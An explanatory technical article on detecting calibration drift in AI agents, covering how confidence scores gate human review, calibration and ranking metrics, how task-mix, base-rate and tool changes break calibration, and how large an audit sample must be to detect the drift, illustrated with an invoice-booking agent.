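# Detecting calibration drift in AI agents after their deployment environment changes

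## Confidence, calibration and the human-review threshold

Calibration drift is a change over time in the relation between the confidence assigned to an AI agent's work and how often that work succeeds. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using outside tools. Its operator can let it act alone when confidence is high and send everything else to a person. How well this works depends on how closely confidence matches the success rate.

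For example, an agent might process supplier invoices by looking up each item in the supplier's product catalogue and booking the cost to an account. Each invoice gets a confidence score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the agent has handled it correctly. The agent books invoices that score 0.90 or above without review and sends the rest to a clerk. For months, about 94% of the invoices it books without review are correct. Then the supplier renumbers its catalogue, and some codes that used to mean equipment purchases now mean equipment rentals. Every lookup still returns a valid code and the confidence scores don't change, but more of the bookings are wrong. The clerk doesn't see these errors because the invoices still score 0.90 or above.

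The numbers in this case are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. ServiceNow's *How Accounts Payable Operations integration with Document Intelligence works* describes sending an invoice to an accounts payable specialist when its extraction confidence falls below a threshold. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, whether a supervisor reviews the suggested invoice details depends partly on the agent's confidence. Banks call the unreviewed route straight-through processing. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, treats a single wrongly approved value as a critical error.

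*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formalizes this with a review threshold t. Documents with confidence of at least t form the auto-accept set, and the rest form the review set. Two measures of performance are the escalation rate, the share of cases that go to a person, and the selective risk, the error rate among the cases the agent handles alone. Where to set t depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a review. In the invoice pipeline of *MADP* (2026), a person spends about 45 seconds reviewing a flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds processing one manually.

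A good confidence score concentrates the errors in the review queue. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested this on question answering with one small model, which got 19% of its answers wrong. With the best score it tested and a threshold of 0.53, the system accepted 62% of the answers without review, and 95% of those were right. Of the answers left for people to review, 43% were wrong.

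### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the text before it. None of these is the probability that the finished answer is correct. There are four common ways to estimate that probability.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one along with its answer. This works even with a closed model that returns only text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), reports that models tend to give high, rounded numbers. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, the stated scores took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, which leaves very few places to set a threshold.

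Token probabilities are the next option, where the provider exposes them. The usual method is to average the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, and the choice of tokens matters a lot. Alves and Vermeersch got a ranking quality of 0.80 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) when they averaged over the answer alone, and 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines token probabilities with the model's stated confidence. The method stops just before the model writes the first decimal of its confidence, reads the probability of each digit from 0 to 9, and averages the digits' values weighted by those probabilities. If the model puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on 8, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the confidence is 0.6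 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

A third method runs the same task several times and uses the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence. This catches errors that vary between runs but misses errors that repeat. When Jin and colleagues queried each document five times, many of the wrong values were identical every time. In the invoice case, five runs would consult the same renumbered catalogue and agree on the same wrong account. Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service can return different results if something behind the service has changed.

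Finally, a separate predictor can estimate whether a run succeeded from its trajectory, the full record of the run, including actions and tool outputs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computes 48 features from the token probabilities along the run, such as how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within a step, and feeds them to a logistic regression. On a set of factual questions, this method scored 0.752 at ranking successes above failures, against 0.655 for the agent's stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) fits a similar predictor to the model's internal activations at the moments when it commits to an action, which requires access to the model's weights. All such predictors learn from past runs with outcome labels, which are verified records of whether each run succeeded, so they reflect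 the environment as it was before the change.

Working systems mix these signals with hand-written rules. In *MADP*, when an invoice's subtotal and tax add up to its total and similar checks pass, the system raises its confidence in those fields to near certainty, even if the model's own confidence was moderate. The arithmetic check would still pass if the catalogue were renumbered.

Confidence signals are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A recorded confidence of 0.93 is therefore hard to interpret later unless the record also includes its source.

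### Calibration, worked on ten invoices

Confidence is calibrated when

P(success | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that the confidence takes. Among all invoices marked 0.90, nine in ten should be correct; among all those marked 0.60, six in ten. The condition concerns groups of cases. One invoice marked 0.90 that turns out wrong proves nothing, since one in ten of them should be wrong.

Here are ten invoices with their outcomes. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

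| Invoice | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | success | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.96 | success | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.94 | failure | 0.8836 |
| 4 | 0.92 | success | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.90 | success | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 0.80 | success | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 0.70 | failure | 0.4900 |
| 8 | 0.60 | success | 0.1600 |
| 9 | 0.40 | success | 0.3600 |
| 10 | 0.20 | failure | 0.0400 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 1.992 / 10, or about 0.199. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Invoice 3, where the agent was confident but wrong, accounts for 44% of the total.

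Calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) requires sorting the invoices into bins by confidence and finding the calibration gap in each bin, which is mean confidence minus observed success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| 0.50 to 0.89 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
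| below 0.50 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

ECE is the average absolute gap, weighted by each bin's share of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ 0.12.

That figure depends heavily on the bins. With all ten invoices in a single bin, ECE falls to 0.04, because mean confidence is 0.74 and the success rate is 0.70. Overconfidence on the high-confidence invoices and underconfidence on the low-confidence ones largely cancel each other out. With one bin per invoice, ECE rises to 0.33. Ten cases are too few to conclude much from, but the choice of bins can also matter in larger samples. Lin and colleagues cite work in which it changed which method came out ahead. An operator who compares ECE before and after a change therefore has to use the same bins for both measurements.

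A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The ten invoices give three points, at (0.94, 0.80), (0.70, 0.67) and (0.30, 0.50). The rightmost point matters most for an agent that acts without review when its confidence is above 0.90, and here that point is well below the diagonal. The agent would book five invoices unreviewed and get one wrong, a selective risk of 20% where its confidence implied 6%.

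### A calibrated forecast can be useless

The agent succeeded on seven of the ten invoices. If its confidence were replaced with 0.70 for every invoice, all ten would fall into a single bin with a mean confidence and success rate of 0.70, so ECE would be zero. But the constant would not help decide which invoices a person should check, because it is the same for all of them.

The constant lacks discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The ten invoices contain 21 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so AUROC is 0.67. The constant's AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

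The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. It equals the calibration error, minus a resolution term that grows as the confidences better separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. The constant confidence of 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.21, and the real confidences have a score of 0.199, where lower is better. The real confidences' better ranking slightly more than offsets their worse calibration.

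A real agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still barely distinguish its successes from its failures. Mammen and colleagues had a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solve Python tasks over several turns, and fitted a confidence score to its token probabilities. The score had an excellent ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520, close to chance. The agent succeeded on 35.6% of the tasks, and the confidence score had a Brier score of 0.230, about the same as predicting 35.6% for every task.

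Alves and Vermeersch show that a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee a usable review threshold. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, but no threshold on it could produce a set of accepted answers that was 90% accurate. A predictor that read the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22, yet it could accept 85.5% of the answers at that accuracy. Platt scaling, a standard correction that passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, then cut the predictor's ECE to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. The test used a single model with 2 billion parameters, and about 98% of the questions came from one reading-comprehension set, so the figures may not carry over to agents. But for agents too, such a curve will be able to repair miscalibration and not bad ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

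A threshold chosen from past results can work even on a badly calibrated score, as long as the relation between score and success does not change. Calibration drift is a change in that relation, so it can make a threshold less reliable whether or not the score was initially well calibrated.

### A short history

These measures come from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, Allan Murphy split it into components in 1973, and the statistician Philip Dawid formalized the idea of a well-calibrated forecaster in 1982. Machine learning researchers took up calibration in earnest after Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that neural networks were often overconfident, and that a one-parameter correction fitted on held-out data fixed much of the problem. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several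 uncertainty methods on data that had shifted from the training data and found that calibration got worse as the shift grew. The networks in these studies mostly assigned one label to one input, and they are several generations older than the models inside current agents. Research on large language models then introduced methods based on stated confidence and sampling, still mostly for single questions. In the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues collected, work on agents is nearly absent before 2024, becomes a distinct wave in 2025 and grows quickly into 2026.

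### How the deployment environment changes

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks state. The deployment environment is everything outside the model that affects whether the agent succeeds, including the harness, tools, data, users, tasks and rules. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

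- A tool or data source starts returning something different. The renumbered catalogue is one example, and a price feed that used to refresh hourly and now refreshes nightly is another.
- The mix of tasks shifts. The company takes on building contractors, whose invoices come with staged payments and unfamiliar layouts. Part of the score in Jin and colleagues' system compares a page with similar past pages, and on a truly new template that part adds little.
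- Different people use the agent, or the same people use it differently. A new branch sends phone photographs of paper receipts instead of PDF files.
- The rules change, and with them what counts as a success. *TRACE* (2026) works through an invoice for $45,000. The agent's written procedure treated anything under $50,000 as standard, while the current policy required procurement review above $25,000. The vendor's database record even carried a flag calling for that review, and the agent passed over it because the procedure did not mention it.
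- Somebody updates a component without telling the operator, such as the text-recognition service that reads the scans. A provider may also replace the language model itself behind an unchanged name. Strictly speaking that changes the agent and not its environment, but the operator has the same problem.

The speed of a change matters as much as its kind. An operator who suspects a sudden change can compare cases from before and after it, but a gradual change has no single date that separates the two. Suppose 2% of a company's invoices move to the new catalogue each week, and the agent's success rate on those invoices is 60% instead of 94%. The overall success rate then falls by about 0.7 percentage points a week, which is easy to mistake for noise, and after ten weeks it has fallen by nearly 7 points. If the supplier migrates the company's branches one at a time, the change is sudden for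 each branch but gradual for the company as a whole, so an operator would have to split the records by branch to date it.

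## Theory: how a change in the environment breaks calibration

Write x for everything visible in a run (the invoice, the prompt, whatever the tools returned) and q(x) for the probability that a run looking like x succeeds. A confidence score s(x) depends only on x, and many different runs get the same score. The success rate at a given confidence is therefore an average:

P(success | s = p) = average of q(x) over all runs with s(x) = p

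This average changes if the mix of runs behind it changes or if q changes. In covariate shift, the mix changes and q stays the same. In concept shift, q changes. In label shift, both change, but only because the overall share of successes changes. Successes still look like earlier successes, and failures like earlier failures. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) reviews these categories under slightly different names. Statisticians worked out the theory for classifiers that assign one label to each input. The algebra needs only a score and an outcome, so it also applies to agents, but the assumptions are harder to defend for them.

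### A different mix of tasks

Suppose half the invoices marked 0.90 come from wholesalers, and the agent always gets those right. The other half come from building contractors, and it gets 80% of those right. The score is calibrated at 0.90, but only on average:

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90

Then the building season starts, and contractors make up 80% of the invoices at that score:

0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84

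The agent handles each type of invoice exactly as well as before, yet its confidence is now 6 percentage points too high.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this hidden spread, known as the grouping loss, in *Beyond calibration*. For the Brier score, it is the variance of q among cases with the same score. In the invoice example, it is 0.01 before the season starts, while the calibration error is zero, so ECE gives no warning. Nobody can observe q directly, but an operator can get a lower bound on the grouping loss by splitting the cases that share a score into groups and comparing their success rates. With a refined version of this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. The same split also shows how far the success rate can fall if only the mix of groups changes. If wholesaler cases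 succeed 100% of the time and contractor cases 80%, no mix of the two can push the success rate among cases scored 0.90 below 80%.

A score that was right for every input would stay calibrated after the change. It would give wholesalers' invoices 1.00 and contractors' invoices 0.80. When the mix moves to 20/80, more invoices get 0.80, and 80% of those still succeed, so mean confidence and the success rate both fall from 0.90 to 0.84. In the equation, q is now the same for all runs that share a score, so the mix of runs at that score no longer affects calibration. Van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) proves the general result for medical prediction models, provided that the new environment contains no kinds of input that were absent from the old one.

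Agents' scores are unlikely to meet this standard, because stated confidence tends to take only a few round values, so tasks of different difficulty almost certainly share one. A weaker standard is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup from a chosen family, such as each type of supplier. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this guarantee to covariate shift, provided the family is rich enough to describe the change. A score calibrated separately for wholesalers and contractors would stay calibrated through the building season, but might not after a switch from typed to handwritten invoices.

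Another option is to reweight old records. Wholesalers' share of the 0.90 group went from 0.5 to 0.2, so each of their old invoices gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each contractor's invoice gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.80 = 0.84, which is correct and requires no new outcomes to calculate. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that this kind of weighting approximately restores calibration, given enough data, when the weights are known or can be estimated well. If they are unknown and can be arbitrarily extreme, the problem can't be solved. A type of invoice that never appeared in the old records has no usable weight. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses a synthetic example to show that recalibrating on old data without the weights can produce the wrong correction even though q hasn't changed.

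### A different base rate

Label shift has its own correction. Let π be the base rate, the overall share of runs that succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success at a given score are

P(success | s) / P(failure | s) = [P(s | success) / P(s | failure)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor compares how often successes and failures get this score. Label shift leaves it alone and changes only the second factor, so

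new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the base-rate odds fall from 4 to 1.5. The new odds are 9 × 1.5 / 4 = 3.375, which corresponds to a probability of 3.375 / 4.375, or about 0.77. The same calculation at other scores gives:

| Stated confidence | Success rate after the shift | Calibration gap |
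|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | +0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | +0.24 |

Scores near 0 or 1 need little correction when the base rate changes. If an agent's successes and failures are so easy to tell apart that nearly all scores are extreme, even a large change in the base rate may do little harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give an example where the base rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and a model that separated the old data well still works. They call such shifts benign.

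When the two classes overlap, even a perfect score fails if their proportions change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show this in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, using the best possible predictor for two overlapping clusters of points that are equally common at first. One cluster then grows to 80% of the data. By the odds formula, a point with a stated probability of 0.5 of belonging to that cluster now has a probability of 0.8. A score that was right for every input stayed calibrated under a new task mix because q stayed the same, but here q itself has changed.

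The 2021 paper also proves that the correction works on bins of scores, so an operator can apply it directly to a reliability table. The correction can magnify errors in the old table, but by the paper's bound, it multiplies them by at most twice the ratio of the largest class weight to the smallest. In the example, the weights are 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 for successes and 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 for failures, so the maximum multiplier is about 5.3. Any error in the estimated base rate adds to the total error.

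All of this assumes that successes and failures each look the same as before. That is plausible when the outcome comes first and produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. It makes little sense for weather forecasts, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), because today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain. An agent's success is usually more like the weather, because success or failure results from the task and the tools. One exception is invoices with an order number that doesn't exist, which no agent could book correctly. If these become more common but look the same as before, the odds correction may be reasonable.

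Applying the label-shift correction when there is no label shift can make a correct score wrong. Take the score that was right for every invoice, 1.00 for wholesalers and 0.80 for contractors. During the building season the overall success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.84, and an operator might mistake this for label shift. The correction would then lower the contractors' score from 0.80 to 0.70, although 80% of their invoices still succeed.

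Heiser and colleagues discuss a safer adjustment for an operator who knows the new success rate but not the type of shift. It subtracts the overall calibration gap from every score, which lowers the Brier score by exactly the square of the gap. In the mistaken case above, the gap is zero, so the scores don't change. But the adjustment can push a score below 0 or above 1, and it removes only the average error, so overconfidence at one score and underconfidence at another may both remain.

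### A tool or a rule that changes

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time when its price feed is current, and always wrong when the feed is out of date. The feed is current 99% of the time, independently of how hard the invoice is. The agent then succeeds on 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94% of tasks. If the feed is later current only 85% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81%. A confidence of 0.94 that used to be calibrated is now 13 points too high. The agent reasons as well as before, and its inputs may look the same, since an old price has the same format as a current one.

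A change in what counts as success has the same effect. If a new purchasing policy makes 8% of formerly correct bookings wrong, a 94% success rate becomes 0.94 × 0.92, or about 86%, even though the invoices and the agent's output haven't changed.

These are concept shifts because q(x) has changed for the same visible x. But the feed example could also count as a change of mix. Runs with a current feed succeed 95% of the time, runs with an old one never do, and their proportions went from 99/1 to 85/15. Unlike with the wholesalers and contractors, x doesn't show which group a run belongs to. If the feed attached a timestamp to every price, the groups would be visible, and a good score could be different for each. Whether a change is covariate or concept shift therefore depends partly on what the system records.

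Real changes may not fit any single category. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) note that an epidemic can change how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms, which violates both the covariate shift and label shift assumptions. They also describe both assumptions as unverifiable. The renumbered catalogue could easily arrive in the same month as a new group of suppliers, and an operator who corrected only for the suppliers would still have the catalogue errors. Methods for estimating a new base rate from unlabelled cases have the same limitation. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explicitly assumes that no concept drift has occurred.

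### Why introspection can't reveal a stale tool

An agent's stated confidence, token probabilities, agreement across repeated runs and internal activations all depend on the model and its inputs. If runs look the same before and after the feed degrades, these signals will have the same distribution. A better method for reading confidence out of the model cannot help, because the signals don't contain the missing information. Lin and colleagues make the same point about noisy tools and changing environments in general. The argument also applies to monitors that learn to predict errors from inputs instead of using outcome labels, because identical inputs produce identical predictions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such monitor.

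Feedback from the environment changes this. The feedback might be a rejected booking, a timestamp or a second source that disagrees. But one piece of feedback may not be enough. Suppose the agent can compare each price with a delivery note, which conflicts with the feed in 90% of cases where the feed is out of date and in 5% of cases where it is current. With a feed that is current 99% of the time, a conflict is usually a false alarm. The probability that the feed is current despite the conflict is

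0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

so the agent's chance of success is still 0.95 × 0.85, or about 80%. At 85% reliability the same calculation gives a 24% probability that the feed is current and a 23% chance of success. An agent that noticed the conflict and reasoned perfectly, but still believed in the old reliability, would be 57 points overconfident on these cases.

The change is visible in the frequency of conflicts, which rises from about 6% of runs to about 18%. To learn from this rise, the agent or an outside monitor must keep a memory across runs. The agent also has to act on the feedback. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models adopted corrupted web-search results 68% of the time on average, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search tends to make agents overconfident.

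### Drift can also produce underconfidence

Most of these examples end in overconfidence because the environment got harder. If it gets easier, the same arithmetic gives underconfidence. When wholesalers rise to 80% of the invoices marked 0.90, the success rate is 96%. When the base rate rises from 0.60 to 0.80, a stated 0.90 should become 0.96.

Repairs are a likely cause of underconfidence. Suppose the operator notices the degraded price feed and correctly recalibrates the agent, so that cases formerly marked 0.94 now get 0.81. If the vendor then fixes the feed, the success rate on those cases returns to 94% and the agent is 13 points underconfident.

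A change can also make calibration look better by accident. An agent that is 6 points overconfident on a hard mix of tasks may become calibrated when the mix gets easier. Its confidence score is no better than before, and the overconfidence will return when the tasks get harder again.

### Why the ranking can survive

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, any strictly increasing distortion leaves it unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a short proof and notes that such a distortion can raise or lower the Brier score. Rounding is not strictly increasing, so it can change AUROC, for example by turning 0.91 and 0.94 into a tie at 0.9.

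Suppose the confidence for each of the ten invoices used earlier to illustrate calibration moves halfway towards 1, so that 0.90 becomes 0.95 and 0.20 becomes 0.60. The invoices keep the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.67. But mean confidence rises from 0.74 to 0.87 against a success rate of 0.70, and the Brier score worsens from 0.199 to 0.217, which is worse than if every invoice had a confidence of 0.70. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that the best threshold on a score can also move a long way while AUROC stays the same.

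After deployment, an agent may keep giving the same scores while the success rate at each score changes. In the simplest case, label shift, the proportion of successes changes but the distribution of scores within successes and within failures does not. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, therefore stays the same, even though cases scored 0.90 now succeed only 77% of the time.

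A degraded tool can lower AUROC without changing which cases are more likely to succeed. For example, a calibrated agent might have confidence 0.90 on half its cases and 0.50 on the other half. If the feed's reliability falls from 99% to 85% for every case, the success rates fall to 77% and 43%. AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.68 because a larger share of the failures now have high confidence. The high-confidence group still succeeds more often, so a new increasing curve fitted to fresh outcomes could restore calibration.

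AUROC can also fall when nothing is wrong with calibration. The score that was right for every invoice is perfectly calibrated both when wholesalers and contractors are equally common and when contractors make up 80%, but its AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.62. Van Amsterdam gives a general rule. When inputs cause the outcome, a change in their mix preserves calibration but generally not discrimination. When the outcome causes the inputs, a change in the base rate preserves discrimination but generally not calibration. He checked part of the rule on published heart-disease models and found that discrimination varied more for models that predict future illness than for diagnostic ones. This is weak support because only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies he used concerned diagnostic models, and all the evidence comes from medicine.

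The ranking is most at risk when a change affects some cases and not others. If one supplier renumbers its catalogue, its invoices may still score 0.94 but succeed 60% of the time, while another supplier's invoices score 0.80 and succeed 80% of the time. The higher-scoring invoices are now less likely to succeed, and no single increasing curve can correct the order. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) state formally in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that one increasing transformation applied to all cases cannot change the overall AUROC, but separate transformations for separate groups can. They also examined 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from one language model. In 66 comparisons, one score ranked answers better within each of the four tasks but worse overall for some mix of those tasks. An operator who checks the ranking separately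 for each supplier could therefore miss a failure in the ranking across suppliers.

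## Theory: why checks on single outputs miss the drift

An invoice booked to the wrong account can pass every check that examines one invoice at a time. The fields have the right format, the account code exists, the subtotal and tax add up, and the confidence is above the review threshold. These checks catch outputs that are visibly unacceptable. Calibration drift may not produce any, because it changes the share of acceptable-looking outputs that are correct.

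### How much one failure proves

If an agent assigns 0.95 confidence to each invoice in a group and is well calibrated, about one in twenty will be wrong, and the chance of at least one error among any 14 of them is already 51%. Checking a single invoice therefore can't confirm or refute the agent's calibration.

Each outcome does carry some evidence about drift, but a check that starts afresh with every invoice never adds it up. Suppose drift would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%. An error is then four times as likely under drift (0.20 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of drift by 4. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the error, they are 4 to 99 after it, or about a 4% probability. A success multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84, so about eight successes cancel one error. If drift would raise the error rate only to 7%, an error multiplies the odds by just 1.4.

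### The size of the audit sample

To add it up, the operator needs an audit sample: invoices drawn at random from those marked 0.95, including the ones the agent booked without review, whose true outcome a person then checks. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of cases needed to tell an error rate p₁ from a baseline p₀:

N ≥ [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

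For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_β is 0.84. With a baseline of 5% and seven audits a day, the results are:

| Error rate after the change | Audits needed | Time at seven a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 22 | just over 3 days |
| 10% | about 150 | 3 weeks |
| 7% | about 820 | 17 weeks |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates, so small changes need large samples to detect. An agent that books 300 invoices a day would make about 700 extra errors in the 17 weeks it takes to establish that its error rate rose from 5% to 7%.

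The figure of 22 is rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation. By one NIST criterion, the sample should be large enough to expect at least five errors at the baseline rate, or 100 cases here. An exact binomial calculation for 22 audits sets the alarm threshold at four errors and gives a 67% chance of detecting the rise, not 80%. Reaching 80% takes 27 audits, or about four days. The approximation is much better for the larger sample.

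Several assumptions make even these numbers optimistic. The formula treats the 5% baseline as known, which is reasonable when testing whether a stated confidence of 0.95 is still right. An operator who must also estimate the old error rate needs about 1,740 audits before the change and 1,740 after it to tell 7% from 5%. The formula also assumes that the error rate jumps and then stays constant. If the rate climbs slowly, the early audits dilute the later ones. Finally, the formula assumes that the operator tests the data only once. Checking the count every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate, which sequential tests are designed to control.

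Audits may also provide less information than the same number of independent audits would. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, point out that several answers to one prompt often share a mistake, so their test counts prompts rather than answers. Invoices from one batch can also share a mistake. If the seven daily audits all come from one batch and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the usual adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, raising it from 820 to about 1,300.

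### How averages hide drift

A large enough sample will reveal a change in the average error rate, but calibration can drift while the average stays the same. Suppose a new version of the text-recognition service raises the success rate on typed invoices from 95% to 99% and lowers it on handwritten ones from 95% to 91%. If the two kinds are equally common and the agent gives every invoice a confidence of 0.95, the overall success rate stays at 95% and ECE stays at zero. More audits would not reveal the problem unless the operator compared the two kinds.

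Dey and colleagues give a starker case of grouping loss. Every answer has a confidence of 0.80, and the 20% that are wrong all confuse minutes with hours. If the confidence had started at 0.90, recalibrating it to 0.80 would have reduced the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 without identifying the problem with time conversions.

A small group can also disappear inside a large one. Suppose the company has 20 suppliers with equal numbers of invoices, and one of them renumbers its catalogue. The error rate on that supplier's invoices goes from 5% to 45%, while the other 19 stay at 5%. The overall rate is then

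0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.07

which takes about 820 random audits to distinguish from 5%. Six audits of that supplier's invoices would be enough. With an alarm at two errors, the exact chance of detecting the change is 84%, and the chance of a false alarm is about 3%.

However, the operator doesn't know in advance which supplier to audit, so they have to check all 20. At six audits each, that makes 120 audits, or about 17 days' work. If each test has a 3% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 suppliers is nearly 50%. To keep that chance at 5%, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%. The exact calculation then requires 11 audits per supplier, with an alarm at four errors. That is 220 audits, or about a month's work, which is still much faster than waiting for the drift to show in the overall average.

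Testing groups separately only works when the drift is concentrated in one of the groups the operator chose. If the error rate rose to 7% for every supplier, separate tests at the stricter level would take about 1,700 audits each, or 34,000 in total, while the pooled test would still need 820. It therefore makes sense to keep an overall test as well. The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes are combined. Twenty suppliers, three file formats and four branches make 240 combinations, most with very few audited cases.

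Dey and colleagues' audit avoids fixed groups by testing whether errors are related to features of the case, but someone still has to choose the features. An audit that uses only supplier and format would miss drift that depends on currency.

### Calibrated steps can make a miscalibrated run

Perfect calibration at every step of an agent's run does not determine how often the whole run succeeds, so checking the confidence at each step is not a sufficient safeguard.

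Suppose a booking takes two steps, finding the price and finding the account, and each is right 90% of the time. In 100 runs, ten fail at the first step and ten at the second. If the same ten runs fail at both, 90 succeed. If the failures are independent, 81 succeed. If the failures never coincide, 20 runs have an error somewhere and 80 succeed. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes:

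P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.90, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The range of possible success rates is narrow for two steps but widens as steps are added. Ten steps that are each right 90% of the time can give a success rate anywhere from 0.90, when all the failures coincide, to zero, when every run fails at exactly one step. Multiplying the ten rates gives 0.35.

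A change in the environment can make an agent's confidence in a whole run inaccurate even when its confidence in each step remains accurate. Suppose an agent makes bookings by looking up a price and an account, and each lookup is right 90% of the time. If both come from the same database and fail together, 90% of bookings succeed, and a confidence of 0.90 in the whole booking is accurate. If the company then moves accounts to a separate, equally accurate service and the two lookups fail independently, only 81% of bookings succeed. Monitoring each lookup separately would not detect this because each is still right 90% of the time.

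The exact success rate of a longer run is still a product, but each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using each step's unconditional success rate instead. The bound depends on how strongly each step's outcome is correlated with success on all earlier steps, and it stops being useful in long runs. In their 20-step example, with each step 90% reliable, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, which the error in a probability can't exceed anyway.

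These results assume that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of agents that retry failed lookups. The arithmetic would hold by definition if a step counted as successful whenever the run could still succeed afterwards, but judging a step would then require knowing what could happen later.

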